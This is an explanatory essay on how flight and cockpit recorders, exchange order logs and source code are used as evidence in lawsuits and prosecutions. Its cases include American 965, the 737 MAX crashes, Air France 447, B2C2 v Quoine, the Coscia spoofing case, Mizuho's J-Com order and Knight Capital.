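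The flight data recorder saves measurements such as speed, altitude, heading, engine power and control positions, and usually keeps the most recent 25 hours. The recorder in the Air France jet that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 stored 1,300 different measurements and signals, according to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air-accident investigation agency.

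The cockpit voice recorder captures the pilots' speech, radio calls and other cockpit sounds. Alarms and small noises can be as useful as words. On the Air France recording, analysts identified the two-second sound of a pilot's seat moving. That recorder overwrote anything older than two hours. A 2024 US law is moving airliners to 25-hour recorders.

Both recorders write to memory chips inside a small armoured case. Under current standards the case must withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour of fire at 1,100°C and the water pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres. A beacon on each recorder emits pulses of sound under water. In 2009 the beacon's battery had to last 30 days, and newer batteries last 90.

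By international convention, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft may take part. The lead country's agency opens the recorders in a laboratory, often with help from their manufacturer, and synchronizes the recorded sounds with the recorded measurements. The American agency is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

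Even with 1,300 measurements, a flight recording can be misread. The Air France recorder normally saved the airspeed shown on the left-hand pilot's display. If that reading became invalid, it saved the right-hand speed instead and did not mark the change. An expert who did not know this could easily think the left-hand pilot had seen a speed that was actually on the right-hand display.

### Keeping the safety board's conclusions from the jury

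Section 1154 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code contains two separate restrictions. The simpler one bars the use of any part of an NTSB report about an accident, as evidence or otherwise, in a civil suit for damages over that accident.

The rule against using National Transportation Safety Board reports as evidence applies to the board's final report, which contains its findings and its view of the probable cause. The board's regulations distinguish this from the factual reports that individual investigators write on matters such as the engines, the weather or the recorder readout. The board does not object to courts admitting the factual reports, and a federal appeals court accepted the distinction in *Chiron Corp. v. NTSB* (1999). Investigators can also testify about what they found, but not about their opinion of the cause. A jury may therefore see a graph of the plane's nose dropping, but each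 side has to hire its own experts to explain why.

One reason for the split is that the NTSB relies on the airline, the aircraft maker and the pilots' union to lend it specialists, and those organisations might be less candid if its conclusions could lose them a lawsuit. The other reason is that jurors might simply adopt the board's conclusions, although the board does not apply the legal tests for negligence or defect and nobody has cross-examined it in front of them.

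Critics can object that the rule withholds the most thorough reconstruction anyone will make and makes a bereaved family pay for another. The arrangement also favours defendants, because a manufacturer's engineers may take part in the investigation from the first day, while the board excludes anyone who represents claimants or insurers. The line between fact and conclusion is also not very clear. "The left sensor read 74 degrees" is a fact, but "the left sensor was wrong" is an inference, even if nobody disputes it.

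In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), a suit over the crash of a vintage biplane, England's Court of Appeal let the trial judge read the official accident report and decide how much weight to give it. United States law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's reports from evidence in damages suits. Concern about the reports' influence on jurors has little force in England, where a judge usually decides such cases alone. The US ban also protects candour less than its supporters suggest, because the board publishes its reports and a claimant's expert can use them to decide what to look for.

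The second restriction covers cockpit recordings. Under the U.S. Code, the board must publish the parts of the voice transcript that it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when most of the factual reports go into the public file. A party who wants the recording itself must persuade the judge that the published material is not enough for a fair trial. The judge reviews the recording in private before deciding. If the judge allows its use, a protective order must restrict it to the case and to people who need it, and the court must seal it if it goes into evidence.

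These limits on disclosing cockpit recordings protect the pilots' privacy and spare their families from hearing their last words on the news. Under the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019), an employee who releases a recording's contents without authority also faces discipline. But the section defines a recorder as a voice or video recorder, so its limits do not apply to the measurements in the flight data recorder. Litigants in American courts can therefore obtain flight data, the best evidence of what the aircraft did, more easily than cockpit recordings, the best evidence of what the pilots were thinking.

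### The wrong beacon near Cali

On the night of December 20, 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, along a valley between two mountain ranges. The crew had accepted a more direct approach than planned and had to reprogram the flight management computer, which steers the aircraft along a stored route. They meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, and one of the pilots entered R, the letter that marked it on their chart.

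The computer's database listed the Rozo beacon only under its full name. The first beacon it listed for R was Romeo, near Bogotá, more than 200 kilometres away. Somebody accepted it, and the Boeing 757 turned left towards the mountains. The pilots noticed something was wrong and turned back, but they kept descending and the plane hit a mountain. The crash killed 159 people, and four survived.

The flight data recorder showed the turn, and the voice recorder showed that the crew had been talking about Rozo. Investigators connected the two using a circuit card from the flight management computer, which they recovered from the wreckage. The card's memory kept its contents without power, and the stored route led to Romeo. This established what the system had done and, in a narrow sense, why, since it had followed the instruction it received.

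The litigation was about who was responsible for that instruction. At the time, an international treaty capped what passengers could recover from an airline unless its staff had committed "wilful misconduct". Judge Stanley Marcus ruled before trial that the crew had committed such misconduct, and a jury awarded one victim's family $565,000. CBS News' *Cali Crash Case Overturned* reports that the Eleventh Circuit overturned the award because a jury, not the judge, had to decide fault. Much depended on whether the pilots knew how much danger they were in. The recorders showed that the descent continued after the crew had lost track of their position, but a juror could still believe that the crew had not understood the danger.

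American had by then paid victims and families about $300 million, according to FlightGlobal, and wanted to recover part of it from Jeppesen Sanderson, which had supplied the navigation database, and Honeywell, which had made the computer. After a nine-week trial in Miami, the jury found that the two companies had produced a defective product, but it put 75 percent of the responsibility on American, 17 percent on Jeppesen and 8 percent on Honeywell, CBS News' *Jury* reports. That split would make the suppliers' share of the $300 million about $75 million.

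The memory card proved that the computer had Romeo as its destination, but nobody could have calculated these percentages from it, because that fact supported both sides' arguments. American attributed the destination to a database that did not match the chart. The suppliers could reply that a crew flying at night among mountains should have checked where the computer was taking them.

### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

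Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were new Boeing 737 MAX 8s with software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by adjusting the horizontal tail when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. Each plane had two sensors to measure that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

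On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS was using the left. The plane's flight data recorder saved the pilots' adjustments to the tail and the automatic ones as separate signals. The graphs that Indonesia's investigators published show an automatic nose-down command followed by a correction from the captain, repeated more than twenty times until the final dive. A single signal for the tail's position would have shown the same movements but left room to argue about whether the pilots or the automatic system made them. The steering angle in a car's recorder leaves the same uncertainty about who or what turned the wheel.

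The Ethiopian recorder showed an even larger error. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one stayed near 15. Four automatic nose-down commands followed. The third had no effect because the crew had cut the power to the motor that moves the tail, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but they could not move the tail enough by hand. When the power came back on, the fourth sent the plane into a dive.

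The recorders were much less helpful in explaining why the sensors gave false readings. Indonesia's investigators traced the Lion Air error to a repair shop that had miscalibrated the sensor. In the Ethiopian crash, Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably broken off the sensor's vane. This disagreement could have decided a manufacturing-defect claim, but it matters far less to a claim about the design, because an airliner's maker has to expect that birds will sometimes hit sensors.

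No jury had to decide between these claims. Boeing acknowledged in 2019 that MCAS had contributed to both crashes, and in 2021 it accepted liability for compensatory damages in the Ethiopian cases. The families then had to prove only their losses, including what the passengers went through before they died, and not a defect or the cause of the crash.

Boeing argued that the passengers had died instantly when the plane hit the ground, and that Illinois law provided no compensation for fear before a fatal impact. Judge Jorge Alonso ruled in 2023 that the jury could hear evidence about the passengers' distress and physical suffering on the flight. The recorders contain nothing from the cabin, so experts have to reconstruct this evidence from the aircraft's movements. From the recorded acceleration and pitch, an expert can work out when people in their seats would have felt light or heavy and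 how steeply the floor tilted. At the end, the plane was traveling at around 500 knots with its nose pointed about 40 degrees down. A medical expert can then describe what such forces do to a body. It is safe to infer that people were terrified, but the inference is the same for everyone on board and reveals little about any particular passenger.

The first jury, in November 2025, took about two hours to award $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg. The sum included $10 million for her pain and suffering and $10 million for grief, according to eNCA's *US jury*. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Crash Victim's Estate Awarded $28 Million by Chicago Jury* (2025) reports that interest agreed by the two sides brought the total to about $35.8 million.

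In May 2026 a second jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who was 24. The Daily Mirror's *US jury awards family of Boeing 737 MAX crash victim $49.5 million* (2026) breaks the award down into $21 million for her experience on the flight, $16.5 million for the loss of her companionship and $12 million for grief. Stumo and Garg were on the same plane for the same six minutes, yet one jury valued that experience at more than twice as much as the other did. The recorder data could not have produced the difference, since it was identical, and the jurors had to put a price on the experience themselves.

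In August 2026, a third jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, a United Nations engineer, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). His widow heard Boeing admit full responsibility in open court, according to Finn's *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

La Télé's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026) reports that the companies and families have settled nearly all the other suits on confidential terms. One settled in January 2026, just after jury selection, according to ch-aviation's *US jury awards $49.5mn in Boeing MAX crash case*. Boeing's admission spared the families years of argument over the cause, but it also meant that no civil jury examined why Boeing had let the software depend on a single sensor. Most of what the public knows about that decision comes from congressional and regulatory inquiries.

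### Two years without the recorders

Air France Flight 447 disappeared on June 1, 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The Airbus A330 had sent two dozen automatic maintenance messages by satellite in its last minutes. Investigators could tell from these that the plane's airspeed readings had stopped agreeing and that the autopilot had switched off, but they knew almost nothing about what the pilots had done.

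The first searchers listened for the recorders' beacons but did not hear them. In the spring of 2010, ships searched another 6,300 square kilometres without success. The investigators then turned to the American firm Metron, whose study appears in the BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012). Metron recalculated where the wreck was likely to be, allowing for the possibility that both beacons had failed. Its results led investigators back to an area that the first search had seemed to rule out. On April 2, 2011, underwater vehicles found the wreck there, 3,900 metres down and about 12 kilometres from the aircraft's last reported position.

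A remotely operated vehicle recovered the Air France recorders a month later. Nobody knew whether they would be readable. Corrosion had badly damaged parts of a similar recorder's memory after less than 40 days in warmer, saltier water off the Comoros. But when technicians opened the first Air France unit, the circuit board looked almost new, according to a seminar paper by the BEA (2012). They had all the measurements within about a day, and the full two hours of sound a day later.

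The data confirmed what the investigators had worked out from the satellite messages. At 2:10:05 a.m. Universal Time, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic engine control, probably because ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed shown on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, and it was wrong for only 29 seconds.

In that time the pilot in the right-hand seat had taken the controls and pulled the nose up. His colleague told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose for a while but then raised it again, and the plane climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled (its wings no longer produced enough lift). A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit at 2:11:42. At 2:14:28 the aircraft hit the sea, falling at about 55 metres a second with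 its nose still up.

### The Air France 447 trials

The BEA's final report begins by stating that it does not apportion blame or liability. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that one of the BEA's investigators told an audience that many people had expected it to name culprits anyway. Naming culprits was a matter for the French criminal courts, whose experts watched the BEA open the recorders.

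Airbus and Air France stood trial for involuntary manslaughter. Under French law a company can commit this offence through ordinary negligence that contributed only indirectly to a death, but the causal link has to be certain. An American claimant seeking damages would only have to show that the link more likely than not existed.

Investigating judges dropped the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, and an appeals court revived it in 2021. After a nine-week trial in 2022, even the prosecutors concluded that they could not establish guilt. The court acquitted both companies in April 2023. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Judge Sylvie Daunis had found four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France. Airbus, for example, had not ordered the replacement of a type of speed probe that had caused trouble on earlier flights. But Daunis said that "a probable causal link isn't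 sufficient". She held that the companies were still responsible under civil law.

The prosecution appealed, and the Paris Court of Appeal heard the case again in the autumn of 2025. On May 21, 2026, it convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to a summary of the judgment (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

A second document, the Cour d’appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), sets out four faults by Airbus:

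- The cockpit's fault display did not give the crew a general message explaining where the failure came from.
- Airbus had not introduced its stall-recovery procedure before the accident.
- It rated the loss of airspeed as "major" when a rating of "hazardous" would have led to mandatory corrective action and the grounding of the aircraft.
- It was slow to tell airlines about the problem.

Air France had not properly trained its crews for the situation and made too little use of reports from its pilots, who had met the same icing problem in 2008 and 2009.

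The court found that each of these faults contributed to the deaths in an "indirect but certain" way, and rejected the defence argument that the pilots' mistakes broke the chain of causation. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible".

The two courts disagreed about what would have happened if the companies had behaved differently. A flight recorder cannot measure that, but it can sometimes show that a different outcome was physically possible. The Court of Appeal relied on experts who said that the crew could still have saved the aircraft at 35,000 feet. According to the flight data, the aircraft fell back through that height nearly three minutes before impact, at about the moment the captain returned to the cockpit. A crew that recognised the stall and knew the recovery procedure would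 have had time to use it.

It is harder to say whether this crew would have done so. The court's reasoning is most convincing on training, because the BEA had found that airline pilots in general got little practice at recognising this kind of stall. It is less convincing on the missing message, because the second pilot read out the other messages in a disorganised way and might have done the same with one more. The earlier incidents can support either side. They gave the companies notice of the danger, but those crews had landed safely without the improvements that the court thought necessary.

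Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal. In its statement *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus pointed out that the conviction contradicted both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Its appeal goes to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law and does not rehear the evidence.

### Why the pilot pulled back

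The BEA's investigators wrote that they needed only hours to understand what happened on Flight 447, but much longer to understand why. This was partly because the data didn't include the speed displayed to the pilot who pulled the nose up. That pilot was sitting on the right, and the recorder saved the speed from the left-hand display.

To work out what the pilot had seen, the investigators used other computers from the wreck. Two had stored fault messages as the speed probes iced up and cleared. The messages had no precise times, so the investigators matched them against the flight data and the sound recording. This let them reconstruct part of what his display had shown, including the guidance bars that indicate whether to raise or lower the nose. The bars had disappeared and come back several times.

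Three months after the readout, the BEA set up a group of three investigators and four outside experts, two of them pilots, to study the crew's behaviour. The group asked whether a different crew would have reacted in the same way. A court needs to know something similar, because an error that most crews would make suggests a fault in the training or the design. The group concluded that the loss of airspeed had taken the pilots completely by surprise, and that they had probably never understood that this was the only thing wrong. They also never realised that the plane had stalled.

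The stall warning may have made this worse. It stopped when the measured speeds became too low for the system to accept as valid, although the stall was deepening. When the pilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back. The recorder data prove this sequence to the second. The warning plausibly misled him, but this is an inference because he never said so on the recording.

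The BEA recommended that airliners also record the right-hand display and carry a camera pointed at the instrument panel. Pilots' unions have long opposed cockpit cameras as an invasion of privacy. A camera would have removed most of the guesswork about what the pilot saw, but investigators would still have had to infer what he believed.

Engineers could explain each MCAS command more directly, because the software followed fixed rules and the flight recorder had saved the false sensor reading that triggered them. The recorder did not show why Boeing had written the rules that way, so investigators needed the company's design documents and its engineers' testimony.

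## Trading losses, order records and programs that can be rerun

In disputes over trading programs, there is usually much less doubt about what the software did, though the outcome can also depend on why someone wrote its rules a certain way. An exchange timestamps every order, cancellation and trade. Traders keep their own records, and brokers, clearing houses and regulators may hold copies too, so if a party loses or alters its records, someone else's are likely to show what was lost or changed. The harm is a sum of money, which a court can often calculate trade by trade.

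The exchange's records show that an order arrived from a trader's program, but not how the program calculated it, and trading firms guard their code closely. But if the program is deterministic, an expert may be able to rerun it, which is not possible with a human driver's or pilot's decisions.

### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers traded cryptocurrencies with one another. One customer, B2C2, was a market maker, a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. Quoine was also a market maker on its own exchange, using a program called Quoter that placed orders based on prices from other exchanges. Quoine's chief technology officer, Mario Gomez Lozada, estimated that Quoter accounted for about 98 percent of the market-making trades.

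The trial judgment, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), traces the incident to April 13, 2017. Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems that day but forgot to update its Quoter program to match. Quoter could no longer get outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. It should have sent an alert, but the alerts were switched off, and nobody at Quoine noticed for six days.

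Quoine's old orders stayed on the exchange, and customers slowly used them up. Two of those customers, Yu Tomita and the trading firm Pulsar, had borrowed ether from Quoine. To check whether they could repay, the exchange's software constantly calculated the cost of buying the ether back from the available sellers. Late on April 19, so few sellers were left that this cost jumped. The software calculated that the borrowers' collateral was too small and began buying ether for them at the best price on offer, however high.

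The forced purchases for Pulsar began at 11:31 p.m. GMT at 0.03949 bitcoin per ether, close to the market rate. They used up Quoine's remaining orders, the most expensive at 0.04233, and then other traders' orders at prices between 0.05 and 1. At 11:52 B2C2's program offered ether at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin. No cheaper offers were left, so the exchange bought from B2C2. A minute later it began closing out Tomita's position as well.

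B2C2 sold 309 ether that night for 3,092 bitcoin, about 250 times the going rate. The bitcoin was worth about $3.7 million and the ether about $15,000 at the exchange rates stored in B2C2's own software. Pulsar's account had held only 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange deducted more than 3,000 and left the balance negative. Lozada cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, pointing out that Quoine's terms made filled orders irreversible.

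Judge Simon Thorley could follow the purchases line by line on a printout from the exchange, which identified each trader by number and gave the prices and times. Neither side seriously disputed this sequence. The printout did not show why the exchange had spent bitcoin that Pulsar did not have. Lozada explained in cross-examination that the designers had forgotten to include a check on the customer's balance. Nobody explained why other traders' programs had offered to sell at up to 25 times the usual price before B2C2's orders arrived, and Thorley left that question open. He counted seven trades, while the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) puts the number at 13, with the same totals.

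### Running B2C2's program again

B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from the best 20 orders on each side of the market. Without a fallback, it would have stopped with an error when there were too few orders. Maxime Boonen, the co-founder who had written nearly all the code, wanted it to run day and night without supervision, so he gave it two "deep prices" to use when orders ran short, 10 bitcoin for selling an ether and 0.00001 bitcoin for buying one.

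Thorley allowed each side one software expert and limited both to questions he had approved. They had to explain how the program had arrived at its price and whether it could detect that the market was short of orders, that its own orders might set off forced purchases, or that Quoine's system had a fault. Both experts studied B2C2's code, and Thorley heard some of their evidence in private to keep it confidential. They agreed on how the program calculated its prices, and Thorley called the software "largely deterministic".

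Quoine's expert, Vikram Kapoor, ran a simulation with only the deep prices as input. It produced an order to sell ether at the extreme price but no order to buy at one, because the purchase would have been worth $2.43, below the software's $20 minimum. Kapoor took this as a sign that the deep prices were more than a safety measure. Boonen answered that the minimum kept trivial orders off the exchange. He had capped the amount of ether the program could sell, but not the bitcoin it could receive, because he considered ether the riskier currency.

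The simulation was good evidence of what the program would do, but it was consistent with both explanations of the design. When Kapoor then gave his view of what Boonen had intended, Thorley ruled that that question was for the judge.

Rerunning a program also requires the right version and all of its inputs. B2C2's sell orders appeared about 20 minutes after Quoine's ran out, because B2C2 had recently sold a lot of ether elsewhere and its software delayed new sell orders to limit the risk. A rerun using only the records from Quoine's exchange would not have reproduced that delay.

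The experts had a more serious disagreement about the program's version. B2C2 had changed settings in its program on April 13, the day Quoter failed, and Kapoor suspected that the change was meant to exploit the failure. He could not examine the code for the change, so he inferred from the timing of B2C2's orders that the program had begun quoting more often. B2C2's expert, Alexis Atkinson, replied that Kapoor had relied on a misleading average and mixed buy orders with sell orders. By Atkinson's analysis, the frequency had not changed. Kapoor conceded that he could not be certain without full details of the change, and Thorley accepted Atkinson's account. A complete history of the settings would probably have made the statistics unnecessary.

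### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. These rules are awkward to apply to trades that no human knew about until they were over.

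Quoine proposed that the judge, Thorley, imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor that night and ask what they would have known. Thorley thought this artificial, since they had chosen to trade by computer precisely so that nobody would have to meet. SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen* (2019) quotes his comparison of a trading program to a kitchen blender, which also has no mind of its own. The knowledge that counts for a blender is that of the cook who fills it and switches it on, but for trading software it is the programmer's, because the programmer decided in advance how the machine would respond.

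The Court of Appeal agreed, by four judges to one. Because the program was deterministic, the judges reasoned that they could trace its output back to the person who had chosen that response. They asked whether Boonen had known, or ought to have known, that only somebody acting under a mistake would accept his deep price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a mistake. They also extended the relevant period for the programmer's knowledge to the moment of the contract, so a programmer who learns of a fault after writing the code and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot rely on his earlier ignorance.

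The best written evidence of Boonen's intentions was the record of how he changed the deep price for selling ether. He first set it close to infinity, then at about 50 bitcoin, and in June 2016 at 10. Kapoor argued that the reductions made it more likely that an exchange would accept such an order, and Boonen admitted that this was one reason for them. He also said that B2C2 had begun trading more currencies, including the volatile South African rand, and that a single extreme price no longer suited all of them. A price of 10 would also limit the damage if another part of his software failed. He wanted prices that B2C2 "would not regret" if somebody accepted them.

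Thorley believed Boonen and found that he had known trades at the deep price were possible but thought them unlikely, and had not considered in detail how they might happen. Thorley called the programming "opportunistic" but not "sinister", and the Court of Appeal saw no reason to overturn that finding. It added that Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, with damages left for a later hearing.

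Although the record of the trades was almost complete, the question of knowledge depended on whether a judge believed a witness. The code and its history narrowed the possibilities, but either an honest programmer or a calculating one could have changed 50 to 10.

### Lord Mance's dissent

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought that the majority's test was almost impossible to satisfy, because it required Boonen to have foreseen this particular breakdown or to have believed that every conceivable trade at his deep price would be a mistake. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. He considered the answer obvious, because B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and he would have allowed Quoine to undo the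 trades.

The majority, however, read the same email as evidence of what Boonen thought after the event, and said his alarm did not suggest that he had set a trap. The majority also objected that the parties had agreed to trade without a final human check, so a court should not add one afterwards.

Mance's test has the practical advantage of depending mainly on market records, which are excellent, rather than on a programmer's memory of a decision made months or years earlier. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, and their prices could have shown whether ether had become 250 times more expensive overnight. The test would be harder to apply to a price that was off by only 20 percent, since reasonable traders could disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

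Reversing trades can also harm people who bought in good faith. Before Quoine cancelled the trades, B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance noted that nobody had raised these sales as an obstacle, and said courts could refuse to reverse a trade where third parties would suffer.

### Programs that learn

Thorley expected the law to develop further for a program that could "be said to have a mind of its own". The Court of Appeal described B2C2's software as both deterministic and unable to develop its own responses to new conditions, though a program can have one of these properties without the other.

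A trained neural network can be deterministic even though the programmer did not choose its responses. Suppose such a network had learned from past trades that asking for 10 bitcoin was profitable when the market was nearly empty. An expert with the saved network and its inputs could rerun it and obtain the same order, but its developer could truthfully say that nobody had thought about the price. Under the majority's test, this would help the developer keep the money unless somebody running the program had noticed the fault in time. Mance's test would work as before, because it does not depend on who chose the price. Language models are harder to rerun, and the explanations they generate may not match what produced their actions.

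### Intent in a cancellation pattern

American prosecutors had already used the design of a trading program to prove what its owner intended. *United States v. Coscia* was a criminal case, not an injury suit, so they had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, was the first person tried under a 2010 law that made "spoofing" a crime. The law defined spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution.

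In 2011 Coscia had a programmer, Jeremiah Park, build two programs to his instructions. Each placed a small order that Coscia wanted to fill, then large orders on the opposite side of the market. The large orders misled other traders about demand or supply and moved the price towards his small order. Once the small order was filled, the program cancelled the large ones and repeated the process in the other direction. A full cycle could take less than a second.

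Park testified that the programs cancelled the large orders after a set time (usually measured in milliseconds), once the small orders had gone through, or as soon as anyone accepted part of a large order. The exchanges' data matched this design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36 percent of Coscia's small orders went through, but only 0.08 percent of his large ones did. Less than 1 percent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 percent of those from other high-frequency traders.

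Coscia argued that fast traders cancel orders all the time and that exchanges offer order types that cancel automatically. A high cancellation rate alone would have been weak evidence. The third situation is much harder to explain innocently, because a trader who wants to buy has little reason to withdraw the moment somebody starts to sell. A jury convicted Coscia in 2015, and he received a three-year sentence. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the conviction in 2017.

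Boonen's intentions were harder to infer from his trades than Coscia's. Coscia's programs had repeated the same pattern for weeks, whereas Boonen's deep price had taken effect on a single night, after a breakdown he had not caused.

### The order that Mizuho could not cancel

When a program does something its makers never intended, people usually dispute how careful the makers were. On December 8, 2005, shares in the staffing firm J-Com began trading in Tokyo. A customer had asked the brokerage Mizuho Securities to sell one share at 610,000 yen. At 9:27 a.m. a Mizuho employee instead entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at 1 yen, ignoring a warning on the screen.

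Mizuho tried to cancel the order, but the exchange's system did not process the cancellation. The sales continued for about ten minutes, until Mizuho ended them by placing buy orders. By then, according to SOFTIC's *みずほ証券対東証控訴審* (2013), Mizuho had sold far more shares than J-Com had issued, at a loss of over 40 billion yen.

The exchange at first blamed Mizuho for entering the cancellation with the wrong price. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's *To all investors and concerned parties concerning the stock* withdrew that explanation, apologised for it and admitted a fault in the exchange's own system. The fault depended on an unusual combination of conditions, which 十亀 (2013), in *みずほ証券対東証控訴審*, sets out one by one:

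- J-Com had no opening price yet, so the exchange had not set the usual limits on how far its price could move.
- The exchange was displaying a special quote, a provisional price that it shows when buy and sell orders are out of balance.
- Mizuho's order was so large that it reversed that imbalance.
- Its price of 1 yen fell outside the limits that the exchange then set, so the system treated it as an order at a different price.
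- The cancellation was for this same order, and it arrived while there were still buyers to match with it.

The cancellation had to wait while the system matched the order with those buyers. A coding error in one condition then made the system treat the partly filled order as completely filled, so it stopped processing the cancellation without looking for the order. Further attempts to cancel failed the same way for as long as the trades continued.

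Mizuho sued for about 41.5 billion yen. The exchange relied on a rule that made it liable to its members only for intentional harm or gross negligence, so proving that the software was faulty was not enough. According to *ジェイコム株誤発注事件* (東城, 2010), the Tokyo District Court based the exchange's liability on two human failures. The exchange had not confirmed the results of a regression test, which reruns earlier tests after a code change to check whether anything else has broken. Its staff had also reacted several minutes too late.

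The Tokyo High Court took a more lenient view of the bug in July 2013. *システム開発・運用と重過失* (弥永, 2013) quotes the court's definition of gross negligence, which requires that the harm was easy to foresee and easy to avoid. The court could not conclude that the bug had been easy to avoid, or easy to find and fix. The long list of conditions supports the court's view, because routine use might not have produced that combination for years. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about the regression test, since such tests exist to catch faults that nobody would otherwise think to look for.

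The exchange still lost, because its staff could have stopped the trading by hand. Its rules required a halt when continued trading would be against the public interest or the protection of investors. SOFTIC describes three employees who watched the market from eight in the morning but could not suspend a share themselves. They had to report to another group and wait for its instructions, and an executive officer had the authority to approve a halt. The Japan Times quotes the presiding judge, Shintaro Kato, as holding the exchange responsible for "failing to suspend overall stock trading promptly".

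This reasoning also explains most of the gap between the claim and the award. The exchange did not have to pay for sales made before it should have stopped trading. The court used the time stamps to separate out the later sales, which had cost Mizuho about 15 billion yen. The court deducted 30 percent because Mizuho had to bear part of the responsibility, as The Peninsula's *Japan court fines Tokyo bourse over $400m bank blunder* (2013) reports. That left about 10.5 billion yen, and another 200 million for legal fees brought the total to the 10,712,128,508 yen given in the Tokyo Stock Exchange Group's *訴訟の判決について* (2009).

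The High Court left the amount unchanged, and Japan's Supreme Court let it stand in 2015. The exchange had already paid 13.2 billion yen, including interest, in December 2009 to prevent Mizuho from enforcing the first judgment, according to Mondo Visione (2013).

### One server with old code

On August 1, 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. The public reconstruction comes from an October 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The case was an enforcement action, not an injury suit.

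The SEC traced the orders to one of eight servers. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning, but a technician had copied it to only seven of the servers. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. To switch on the new code, Knight reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order, that had once activated Power Peg. The seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg.

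Power Peg split a customer's order into many small ones and was supposed to stop when it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted them and had not tested Power Peg afterwards, so the function kept sending orders without limit. The system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

Knight's staff made the losses worse while trying to find the cause. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began running Power Peg too. The trading records showed a huge number of orders from Knight, but to explain them the SEC also needed the code on each server, the history of its changes and the sequence in which staff had installed and removed it.

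Knight paid a $12 million penalty and settled without admitting or denying the findings, so nobody tested the SEC's account at a trial. The most damaging evidence was a set of 97 easily understood emails that Knight's system automatically sent to staff before the market opened. They mentioned the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

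## Experts who read the source code and test for faults

The SEC could explain Knight's orders because it had both the trading records and the code. In the lawsuits over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, the plaintiffs' experts had the code but hardly any records. The engine computer in a 2005 Camry did not log its own software failures, and the car's event data recorder kept nothing from the seconds before a crash. Drivers said their cars had sped up by themselves, while Toyota said the drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

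Toyota recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010, mostly because the accelerator pedal could stick or get trapped by a floor mat. Claims Journal (2013) reports that plaintiffs in many of the death and injury suits blamed the cars' electronics for accelerations that mats and sticky pedals did not explain. Toyota won both injury cases that reached a verdict before October 2013.

### How an electronic throttle can fail without a trace

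The throttle is a valve that lets air into the engine, and more air means more power. In older cars, a mechanical link connects it to the accelerator pedal. Toyota replaced that link with an electronic system in the Camry, starting with model year 2002. Sensors measure how far the driver has pushed the pedal, software in the engine control module calculates how far the throttle should open, and a small motor opens it. The module then adds fuel to match the air.

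The pedal has two sensors, so the software can compare their readings. The module also has two processors, a main one that runs the throttle software and a monitor chip that checks it. If the software detects a fault, it can limit the throttle, cut the fuel or stop the engine, and it normally stores a diagnostic trouble code that a mechanic can read later.

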